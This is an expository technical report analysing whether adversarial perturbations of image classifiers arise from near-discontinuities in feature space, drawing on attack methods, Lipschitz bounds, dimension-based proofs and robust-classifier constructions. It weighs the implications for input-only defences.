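# Adversarial perturbations, discontinuities in feature space, and defences that act only on the input

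## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted every input number up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the two pictures and points out that a person sees no difference between them. Most of the research is on images, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also lists such attacks on classifiers of text, malware and network traffic.

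According to one explanation, adversarial attacks work because the network's internal description of an image can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, and attackers search for the places where it does. If that is right, a defence that only cleans up the input may not fix the fault in the description.

Definitions of "adversarial example" (the altered input) vary. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers one that doesn't require the change to be small. The explanation above only makes sense for small changes, though, because we expect a large change to an image to produce a large change in its description.

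### Inputs, features and distances

A deep classifier $f$ consists of a feature extractor $\phi$ and a simple decision rule $h$. The extractor turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $z = \phi(x)$, called its features, and the decision rule turns the features into a label, so that $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$. Usually $h$ computes a score $w_j \cdot z + b_j$ for each class $j$ and picks the class with the highest score. Feature space is the space that contains $z$. In principle any internal layer has a feature space, but most authors mean that of the layer just before the final decision.

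A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* resizes its photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Feature vectors are much shorter, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. The wide CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) has 640 filters in its last stage. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for photographs, ends in 4,096 features.

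To say that a change is small, one needs a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a perturbation $\delta$. The two common choices are

- the max norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single input number;
- the Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use, and it has meaning only for a specified norm. The panda perturbation has a max norm of 0.007, but because it covers 150,528 numbers, its Euclidean norm is about 2.7. Neither norm captures what people notice in a picture. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats, but defend their use, arguing that a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

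A function $\phi$ is continuous at $x$ if we can keep $\phi(x')$ as close to $\phi(x)$ as we like by keeping $x'$ close enough to $x$. Standard feature extractors are continuous everywhere because they chain together continuous operations (multiplying by weights, replacing negative numbers with zero, taking the largest of several values). Only the label jumps, as it must somewhere for any classifier with more than one label, even a perfect one. So a claim about discontinuities in feature space cannot be literally true of ordinary networks and has to be about how steeply the features change.

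The Lipschitz constant measures steepness. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le L \, \|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can then move the features by at most $L\epsilon$. Take a function of one variable that is 0 up to $t = 0$, climbs in a straight line to 1 at $t = 0.001$, and stays there. It is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. An attacker with a budget of 0.007 can cross the whole slope in one move, and for that attacker the function might as well jump. For an attacker with a budget of 0.00001 it is an ordinary incline. A near-discontinuity is a place that is steep in this relative sense, where a change within the budget acts like a jump.

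### The argument in premises

With those terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. The feature vector is much shorter than the input.
2. Training pushes the extractor to separate the classes, and the usual training loss contains no term for keeping neighbouring inputs together.
3. As a result, some inputs within the budget of each other get distant features, about as distant as those of different classes.
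4. Attackers can find such inputs with a feasible amount of computation.

People who accept all four also tend to conclude that a defence must change the features or at least take account of them.

The architecture sets the length of the feature vector, so anyone can confirm that it is short by counting its entries. Anyone can also check what the usual loss contains by reading its formula. Inner layers, however, are often larger than the input. The first wide stage of the CIFAR-10 network above holds 160 × 32 × 32 = 163,840 numbers, more than fifty times as many as the input, so the extractor expands the data before compressing it.

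The other two premises are empirical. Whether trained networks send neighbouring inputs far apart has to be checked by examining the networks, because compression and class separation do not require this. Average brightness, for example, compresses 3,072 numbers to one and never increases the distance between two inputs, yet it would separate photographs of snow from photographs of coal fairly well. The theorem about dimension that is sometimes invoked here concerns continuous maps that never merge two inputs, whereas classifiers merge inputs all the time.

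Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to study deep networks by searching for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for every sample they tried on every network they studied, including AlexNet and several small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The changes were hard to see. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as strong left none. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the learned mappings are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent", and described the adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits.

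Szegedy and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the network's steepness. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so they bounded each layer of AlexNet separately. The bounds run from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. Their product up to the 4,096 features, leaving out the normalisation layers, is about 200,000. Under this bound, a change to the input of Euclidean length 0.01 could move the features by as much as 2,000. The result is weak because it only caps the steepness and doesn't show how steep the network gets anywhere in particular. Szegedy and colleagues stress that large bounds do not imply adversarial examples, though small ones would rule them out.

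Biggio and Roli (2017) make the claim about features most clearly in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. They argue that the vulnerability of deep image networks comes mostly from the learned mapping from input to features, because samples close together in the input "may be very far in deep space". Their evidence is a study of a robot's vision system in which the features of attacked images became indistinguishable from those of another class.

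It is tempting to think that every successful attack already proves the point, since the label depends only on the features and the features must have moved. They must have moved, but perhaps not far. Suppose the correct class $c$ leads class $j$ by a score gap $g$. To overturn that lead, the attacker needs a feature change $\Delta z$ with $(w_j - w_c) \cdot \Delta z > g$, which requires

$$\|\Delta z\|_2 > \frac{g}{\|w_j - w_c\|_2}.$$

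If an image starts close to the decision boundary, a modest feature shift is enough to change its label. The argument depends on shifts comparable to the distance between classes, and only measuring the features can show those.

Goodfellow and colleagues offer a rival account of the steepness, pointing out that a plain linear score $w \cdot x$, which has no discontinuities, has the same weakness. If the attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $n$ = 150,528, $\epsilon$ = 0.007 and an illustrative $m$ of 0.01, that is about 10.5. Random signs almost never line up with the signs of the weights, so most of the small changes cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically change by only about 0.03.

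Both accounts predict large effects from small changes and explain why noise is harmless, but they differ on the shape of the function. On the linear account, the slope is roughly the same everywhere and the large effects come from the number of inputs, while on the discontinuity account they come from particular places where the function is unusually steep. In the same paper, a single straight step computed from the slope at the original image was enough to make one type of network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, at a generous budget of 0.25. This result favours the linear account, because a discontinuity some distance from the image would not show up in the slope at the image itself.

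The simplest version of the cliff story does not easily explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained separate networks on each part. Perturbations built for one network, scaled up to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, gave a network trained on the other half an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If steep places were accidents of a single training run, a second run on different data should not produce them in the same spots. The cause must involve something common to the data or to the way networks learn.

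### Two ways to respond

A feature-space defence works on the network's internal features. It may constrain them (Szegedy and colleagues suggested a training penalty on each layer's Lipschitz bound), push the classes further apart, clean the features as they pass through the network, or monitor them for unusual values. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for new perturbed inputs and trains the network on them, which also reshapes the features without specifying how they should change.

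Biggio and Roli argue that once an attacked image has the same features as a genuine image from another class, no decision rule applied to those features can tell the two apart. They conclude that only retraining or re-engineering the deeper layers will fix the problem.

An input-space defence alters the image before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. The alteration $T$ may be a simple filter, a trained denoiser, or purification, in which a generative model moves the input back towards natural data. Purification relies on the assumption that natural images lie near the data manifold, a lower-dimensional set within the space of all possible images, and that perturbations push them off it.

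Defences that act only on the input are attractive mostly for practical reasons. One filter can serve many models without retraining or access to their weights. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) argues for this approach using the example of ready-made networks from public collections, which a user can download and combine with a noise-reduction step.

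Biggio and Roli's "only" is logically too strong. Their argument rules out repairs that come after the features, but not those that come before them, since a $T$ that sends an image and its perturbed copy to nearly the same point can keep the steepness of $\phi$ from mattering. The difficulty remains, however, because the defended system computes $h(\phi(T(x)))$, and an attacker who knows about $T$ can treat $\phi(T(x))$ as one longer feature extractor. If $T$ leaves a small part of the perturbation and $\phi$ is steep there, the attack still works. If $T$ is itself steep somewhere, it gives the attacker new places to search.

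### How attackers search

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights to lower it. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda example, takes one step, moving every input number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.

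Projected gradient descent (PGD), the version that Mądry and colleagues established as the standard, takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss (not the Lipschitz constant), $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step exceeds the budget, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the search from several such points. When Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around single images, it ended at many different points with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

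The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It depends heavily on the strength of the attack's search. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. These last three figures are upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy at that budget, because a better search could find more errors.

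PGD can also fail outright. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the network's confidence in the correct label approaches 100%, and eventually the computer rounds it to zero. Researchers call this gradient masking: the errors still exist, but the gradient no longer leads PGD to them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in this state. Dividing all its scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any decision, and gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

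To make such mistakes rarer, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. They ran the set on more than 50 published models, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, the accuracy was lower by more than 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. It is still in common use; for example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation examples per model.

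How much the attacker knows matters as much as the search method, and two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse. White-box and black-box usually describe knowledge of the model. For defences, the more important thing is knowledge of the defence itself, for which *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) gives three levels, written with detectors in mind:

- An unaware attacker knows the classifier but not that anything protects it.
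- A partly aware attacker knows what type of defence is in place but lacks its details, and has to build a substitute to practise on.
- A fully aware attacker knows the defence's design, training data and outputs.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to target the whole defended system. Against an input filter, an unaware attacker perturbs images to fool the bare classifier and hopes the perturbations survive filtering, while a fully aware attacker searches for perturbations that defeat the filter and classifier together. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* treats the unaware attacker as realistic and the fully aware one as an extreme case. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who do not know about the defence, since security engineers have long assumed that a method will leak. A defender may keep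 some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not the method. Their position is sounder for judging whether a defence works at all, because success against an unaware attacker may only mean that the attack was not designed to get past the defence.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof covers every function that meets its assumptions, so it applies to trained networks and real images only if they meet those assumptions. Some proofs concern a particular defended system. For example, randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. This yields a radius within which no attack can change that answer, whatever the attacker knows.

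Measurements inside trained networks can show how far a given perturbation moves features, and whether they end up among those of another class. These measurements bear directly on the claim that neighbouring inputs get distant features. Since any wrong label involves some movement, measurements alone cannot establish that the movement explains the vulnerability. Establishing that requires experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

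One successful attack within the stated budget refutes a claim that a defence is robust, but no number of failed attacks confirms it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. They also show that random testing helps little, since a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion. Most of what is known about defences nevertheless comes from trials. NIST observes that people adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice, without proofs, and that new attack techniques may defeat them.

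## Proofs about dimension reduction and discontinuity

*Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (Badger, 2023) is the most direct attempt to prove that reducing an input's dimension must create near-discontinuities. It starts from a theorem of topology and adds measurements on small networks. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to networks in the way the argument requires.

### The theorem and the claim about networks

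A map is one-to-one if different inputs always get different outputs, and onto if it reaches every point of the target space. A bijection is a map that is both, so it can be undone, because each output comes from exactly one input. Let $\mathbb{R}^n$ be the space of lists of $n$ real numbers. The theorem is that no bijection between $\mathbb{R}^n$ and $\mathbb{R}^m$ is continuous if $n \neq m$.

The proof is easy to picture for a one-to-one map from a plane to a line. If two curves cross on the plane and the map is continuous, it sends the first curve to an unbroken stretch of the line, with the image of the crossing point inside that stretch. Because the map is one-to-one, the rest of the second curve must land outside the stretch. Points on the second curve that are extremely close to the crossing therefore land at least some fixed distance from its image, so the map jumps there, which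 contradicts continuity.

Badger concedes that neural networks are continuous and that they are not one-to-one over all possible inputs, but claims that they behave like bijections on their data. As evidence, he ran trained classifiers on four image collections and recorded the smallest distance between the outputs for any two images, measured as the sum of absolute differences. The smallest distance was 0.92 for MNIST, 0.85 for CIFAR-10, 5.35 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.016 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes, with duplicates removed), so no two images shared an output. In one classifier, training raised this distance about a hundredfold from a starting value of 0.03. He concludes that training pushes a classifier towards a bijection from many dimensions to few. Such a bijection has to be discontinuous, so he argues that the classifier comes to approximate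 a discontinuous function, which results in adversarial examples.

### From a finite dataset to a whole space

The weak step is going from the dataset to the whole space. A bijection must keep every point of the space distinct, but a dataset contains only finitely many of them.

Linearly projecting CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, onto a random 640-dimensional subspace never increases the distance between two inputs. The projection maps two different images to the same output only if their difference lies exactly in the discarded directions, which has probability zero for a random subspace. The probability that this happens to any of the roughly 1.8 billion pairs among CIFAR-10's 60,000 images is still zero. The smallest distance between outputs is therefore positive, as in Badger's measurements, even though the map is not steep anywhere. The smallest distance is also a poor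 measure of how close a network is to a bijection, because multiplying all the scores by 100 increases it a hundredfold without changing any label.

Even a true bijection between spaces of different dimension, which must be discontinuous somewhere, need not be discontinuous at the data. Badger states that a bijection from the plane to the line is discontinuous at every point, but this is too strong. To construct a counterexample, choose a point on the plane and a point on the line. Cut the area around the first into ever smaller rings, cut the line around the second into matching pairs of intervals, and pair off the points of each ring with the points of its intervals (this is possible because both sets have the same infinite size). Inputs near the chosen point then land near its image, at most twice as far away as they started, so the map is continuous there. The same construction works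 around any finite number of points at once, so the map can be continuous at every image in the dataset.

The theorem implies that an extractor that turns 3,072 numbers into 640 must either be discontinuous or give some different inputs the same features. Ordinary networks are continuous, so they give some different inputs the same features. For these networks, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem also shows that around any image $x$, at any distance, there is a perturbation $\delta$ for which $\phi(x+\delta) = \phi(x-\delta)$.

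### The expansion ratio

Badger's measurements deserve a separate look, since networks might have near-discontinuities even if the theorem doesn't explain them. He compares how much the output changes along the attack direction with how much it changes along a random one:

$$r = \frac{\|O(x) - O(x_a)\|_1 \,/\, \|x - x_a\|_1}{\|O(x) - O(x')\|_1 \,/\, \|x - x'\|_1}.$$

Here $O$ is the network's output, $x_a$ is the image after one fast-gradient-sign step of size $\eta$, $x'$ is the image plus random noise scaled by the same $\eta$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. At a real jump in the attack direction, the output changes by a fixed amount however small the step is, so $r$ should grow without limit as $\eta$ shrinks. He tracked $r$ mostly for steps between 0.1 and 0.00001.

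A large expansion ratio alone is not evidence of a discontinuity. Suppose a score adds up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image with equal weights $w$. An aligned step of size $\eta$ in each pixel changes the score by $784\,w\eta$. If the step has random signs, the pixel changes mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by $\sqrt{784}\,w\eta = 28\,w\eta$. The expansion ratio is therefore about 28 at every step size, even though the function is linear. With 150,528 inputs, it would be about 388.

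Only a ratio of aligned to random change that grows as the step shrinks could point to a discontinuity, and the ratio can also grow without one. Suppose each weight is 1/28 and the score cannot change by more than 1, much as a network's confidence levels off near 100%. At a step of 0.1, the aligned change is capped at 1 and the random change is about 0.1, so the ratio is 10. At a step of 0.01, the changes are 0.28 and about 0.01, so the ratio is 28, and it stays there for smaller steps. In a standard network the ratio must also level off eventually, because the network is nearly linear very close to almost any input. A ratio that keeps growing down to steps much smaller than an attacker needs would be evidence for a near-discontinuity.

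In Badger's experiments, the ratio grew as the step shrank for classifiers and for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images from random numbers and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. It stayed fairly flat for wide autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and for a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. Autoencoders that squeezed the image through a narrow middle layer had higher ratios, and the narrowest had the highest. This is consistent with an effect of dimension but doesn't separate it from an effect of depth, because the autoencoder that narrowed to 125 units had eleven hidden layers and the one that narrowed to 250 had seven.

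The GAN generator is a bigger problem for the theory. It maps 100 numbers to 768, and the ratio between its widest and narrowest layers is about the same as in the 250-unit autoencoder. The expansion ratio grew strongly in the trained generator but very little in the untrained one. Training does not change layer widths, so they cannot be the whole cause, and Badger himself attributes the generator's behaviour to the way GANs learn.

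### Large effects from linear functions

Goodfellow and colleagues' rival account uses a linear score, which has no steep regions. Suppose the score has 150,528 inputs and a weight vector of length 1 with equal entries, and an attacker can change each input by up to 4/255. Changing every input by 4/255 with the same sign as its weight moves the score by $\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$, while changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by 0.016.

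This score has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 in the Euclidean norm, so it does not amplify the perturbation. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of 6.1, and it seems tiny only because the max norm measures the largest change to any single input number. Part of an apparent jump in feature space may come from measuring inputs with one norm and features with the other.

Real linear classifiers are fragile in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but a person can still read the digits.

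Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in terms of discontinuity, also reported measurements that count against that description. They measured the average change per pixel needed to make a model misclassify every MNIST training image. It was 0.062 for a linear classifier, 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and 0.065 for one with two layers of 200. The comparison is imperfect because the deep networks were much more accurate on clean images, but extracting features made them hardly any more or less fragile than a weighted sum of pixels.

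Theorists have proved something similar for networks with random weights, the state of a network before training. A random linear function of $d$ inputs usually has a small output relative to its slope, so a step about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the input is enough to flip the output's sign. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Daniely and Shacham, extends this to random ReLU networks (networks that replace negative values with zero) in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Badger presents his theory as a further explanation of that result. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, shows that the narrowing is unnecessary by proving the same result for fixed depth and a wide range of widths, including layers of equal width. The attack works in their proof because the network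 is very close to linear in a fairly large ball around the input. Narrow layers still matter, because the narrowest layer up to a given point in the network limits the dimension of the ball's image at that point. The paper also shows that extremely deep random networks are almost constant, so an attacker can barely change their output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removes the remaining upper limits on width.

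These theorems describe a limit that real networks don't reach. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the width of the narrowest layer exceeds the logarithm of the widest layer's width, raised to a power of at least 240. No one could build a network that wide. The theorems also don't establish whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Still, they show that layers can shrink and attacks can succeed without any discontinuity.

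### Why layer-by-layer bounds say little

Trained networks could have steep places for other reasons. The obvious way to rule them out is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' constants, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) used a different set of weights and got a bound of 36 million for the whole network, but thought the true constant was probably far lower.

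The product is too high because the layers rarely all apply their maximum stretch to the same change in the input. A linear layer's constant is the most that it stretches any direction, and it usually stretches only one direction that much. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. The ReLU steps between layers can switch coordinates on and off, but can only partly correct a mismatch. Scaman and Virmaux show that for two random directions, the best overlap that any such switching can achieve tends to $1/\pi$ as the dimension grows. If one direction dominates each layer, the product is then about $\pi^4 \approx 97$ times too high for a network with five linear layers.

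They checked the gap on small networks with only two inputs, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the search found 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the search found 17.1, so the product grew nearly 600-fold while the search's estimate grew less than threefold. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several bounds and finds that the plain product is the worst.

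Better methods exist, but none can be both exact and fast on every network unless P = NP. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating it within any factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. This is because, given one network, we can build another whose Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the first never gives a positive output. Even a very crude approximation would have to distinguish zero from non-zero, which is already NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse.

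Computing the slope at many real images and keeping the largest gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, did this for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. The product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude higher than the largest slope they found. In a toy problem with two inputs, the largest slope at the data was 136, a dense search of the whole space gave 144, and the product bound was 389. This suggests that slopes at the data are a much better guide to the constant than the product bound, although sampling can miss a thin steep region.

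One of their findings favours the discontinuity account. Training made their networks much steeper, and in one small network the largest slope at the training data grew 63-fold. But when they also computed slopes at adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images, the estimate barely rose, which suggests that attacks don't end on cliffs. An attack might still cross a cliff and stop on the flat ground beyond it, so slopes at the end points can't settle whether discontinuities explain attacks. These slopes also can't show how much a perturbation grows from layer to layer, which has to be measured inside a trained network.

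### One feature too many

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, also attribute the problem to the features, but they assume continuity. They compare the trained model with an "oracle", a classifier that gives the true labels, such as a human annotator. Each has its own feature extractor, decision rule and measure of distance between features. The model is "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that have the same true label and are close in the oracle's feature space.

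Their main theorem makes robustness depend on how the two feature spaces relate, because inputs that are close for the oracle must also be close for the model. So a single feature that the oracle does not use can be enough to make an accurate model vulnerable. Suppose the oracle labels an image by the sign of a feature $a$, while the model uses the sign of $a + 0.1b$, where $b$ is correlated with $a$ in ordinary data. An image with $a = b = 1$ scores 1.1. No function in this example is steep, but an attacker can still flip the model's label by leaving $a$ unchanged and pushing $b$ below −10. The oracle detects no change because it uses only $a$.

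The result has two limits. The extra feature $b$ does harm only if the decision rule gives it nonzero weight. Also, "close" means close for the oracle, so a change can count as small even if it alters many pixels a lot. To show that a small pixel change is enough, one must also assume that such a change can move $b$ far enough to change the decision, which brings back the question of steepness. Wang and colleagues describe this as an uneven stretching of the input space, in which the inputs that the model treats as close form a very thin ellipsoid and the attack moves along its thin direction. They also suggest that attacks transfer because different networks learn similar unneeded features. This would explain transfer, which accidental cliffs cannot, but they offer it as an interpretation and do not test it.

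On this account the danger comes from having too many dimensions, whereas on Badger's it comes from losing them. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, report that dimension reduction brings less robustness than theory predicts, and they blame the training algorithm. Gradient descent makes slow progress in directions where the data hardly vary, so the weights there stay badly fitted. This makes the classifier vulnerable when the main directions of variation are not enough to separate the classes. They prove this for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network, again without any discontinuity.

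### Robust classifiers exist if the classes are far apart

A steep change in a classifier's output does harm only if it is close to the data. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives a simple example, a classifier that splits the space halfway between two points of different classes. Its output jumps at the split, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet a small change to either point does not alter the label assigned to it. If the two points were very close together, any function that classified both correctly would have to be steep near them.

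The distance between real classes is therefore important. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured it in the max norm for four image collections. They left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, and in Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

| Collection | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
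|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every case the distance is more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two inputs of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is robust to every perturbation up to size $r$. Their proof constructs it. For each class $i$, let

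$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all inputs of class $i$, and choose the class with the smallest value. An input of class $y$ has $f_y = 0$ and $f_j \ge 2$ for every other class. Moving it by at most $r$ changes each value by at most 1, so $f_y$ is still no larger than 1 and every other value is still at least 1. The right class stays in front, except for a possible tie at exactly $r$.

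This construction is a counterexample to the claim that compression and class separation together force near-discontinuities. For CIFAR-10, it reduces 3,072 numbers to ten. If the measured gap of 0.212 held for all images, $r$ would be 0.106, and an attacker with the usual budget could move each of the ten values by at most 0.29, while the gap to overcome is 2.

The proof does not show how to find such a classifier. Computing $f_i$ requires knowing every possible image of each class, but Yang and colleagues could measure distances only within finite collections of images. They acknowledge that the full distributions may be closer together. Proofs based on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional volume to gather near boundaries, use different assumptions about the data and have more pessimistic conclusions.

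Ordinary training does not find these gentle functions. Yang and colleagues estimated steepness by searching within the perturbation budget around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network had an average steepness of 426 and a robust accuracy of zero under ten steps of PGD. A network trained with TRADES, a robust training method that penalises changes in the output near each image, had a steepness of 13 and a robust accuracy of 48.6%. These results fit the idea that steepness causes the vulnerability, but only loosely. A network trained with a gradient penalty had a steepness of 28.5 and a robust accuracy of 21.3%, while an adversarially trained one with nearly the same steepness, 26.2, reached 43.5%.

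The robust networks also generalised badly. The adversarially trained one classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, and the gap was much wider on attacked images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which uses classifiers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design, similarly concludes that robust classifiers are available but need a great deal of data to generalise.

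### Different inputs with the same features

Continuous networks that reduce the dimension have to map some different inputs to the same output, which can itself be a fault. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied images that look entirely different to a person but have identical class scores.

To find them, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first 1,000 as scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet18, a standard network.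 A gradient search also found images with nearly matching scores for the conventional ResNet152, so the effect does not depend on the unusual design.

They trace the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards predicting the label but not using all the evidence for it. If a few features are enough to classify the training data, the network can ignore the rest. In a synthetic task with two spheres in 100 dimensions, one ten times as large as the other, their network classified every sample correctly, but they could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

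These examples usually involve large changes to the image, so they are a different failure from adversarial perturbations as this report defines them. But a follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), found the same failure within a norm-bounded budget too, and classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more prone to it than undefended ones. A defence that flattens the features everywhere can therefore make a network insensitive to changes that should affect its output.

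### Which premises survive

The first two premises of the discontinuity argument are true, since the feature vector is short and the usual loss does not keep neighbouring inputs close together. But the third does not follow from them, because the classifier of Yang and colleagues compresses its input and separates the classes without changing steeply near the data.

The third premise may still be true as an empirical observation about networks trained in the ordinary way. The steepness figures for CIFAR-10 suggest that it is, but they describe the network's outputs, not its features. As for the fourth premise, attackers clearly do find wrong labels easily, but they find them just as easily in linear classifiers, so their success is not evidence that they are finding discontinuities.

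This also weakens the case that a defence must change the features. If reducing the dimension made steep features unavoidable, retraining could not remove them, and a defence could only try to keep attackers away from them. But gentle features are possible in principle, and how much steeper the features of trained networks are is an empirical question.

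## Proofs about high-dimensional data

A rival explanation is that adversarial examples arise mainly from the high dimension of the input space, not from the features a network learns. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small region where the network makes mistakes can lie close to almost every input. If this fully explains adversarial examples, a network will be vulnerable whatever features it learns.

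### How a small region can be close to almost everything

The explanation relies on concentration of measure. With its values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a CIFAR-10-sized image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. If images fill this cube evenly, two random images are typically 22.6 apart, while the cube's diagonal is 55.4 long.

Now let the error region be the darkest 1% of points. A random point's average brightness is nearly always very close to 0.5, because high and low values mostly cancel. Along the diagonal from black to white, the standard deviation of the points' positions is only 0.29, however many dimensions the cube has. The darkest 1% and the brightest 1% are 4.65 standard deviations apart, a distance of about 1.34. Darkening almost any point in the cube by that distance therefore moves it into the error region.

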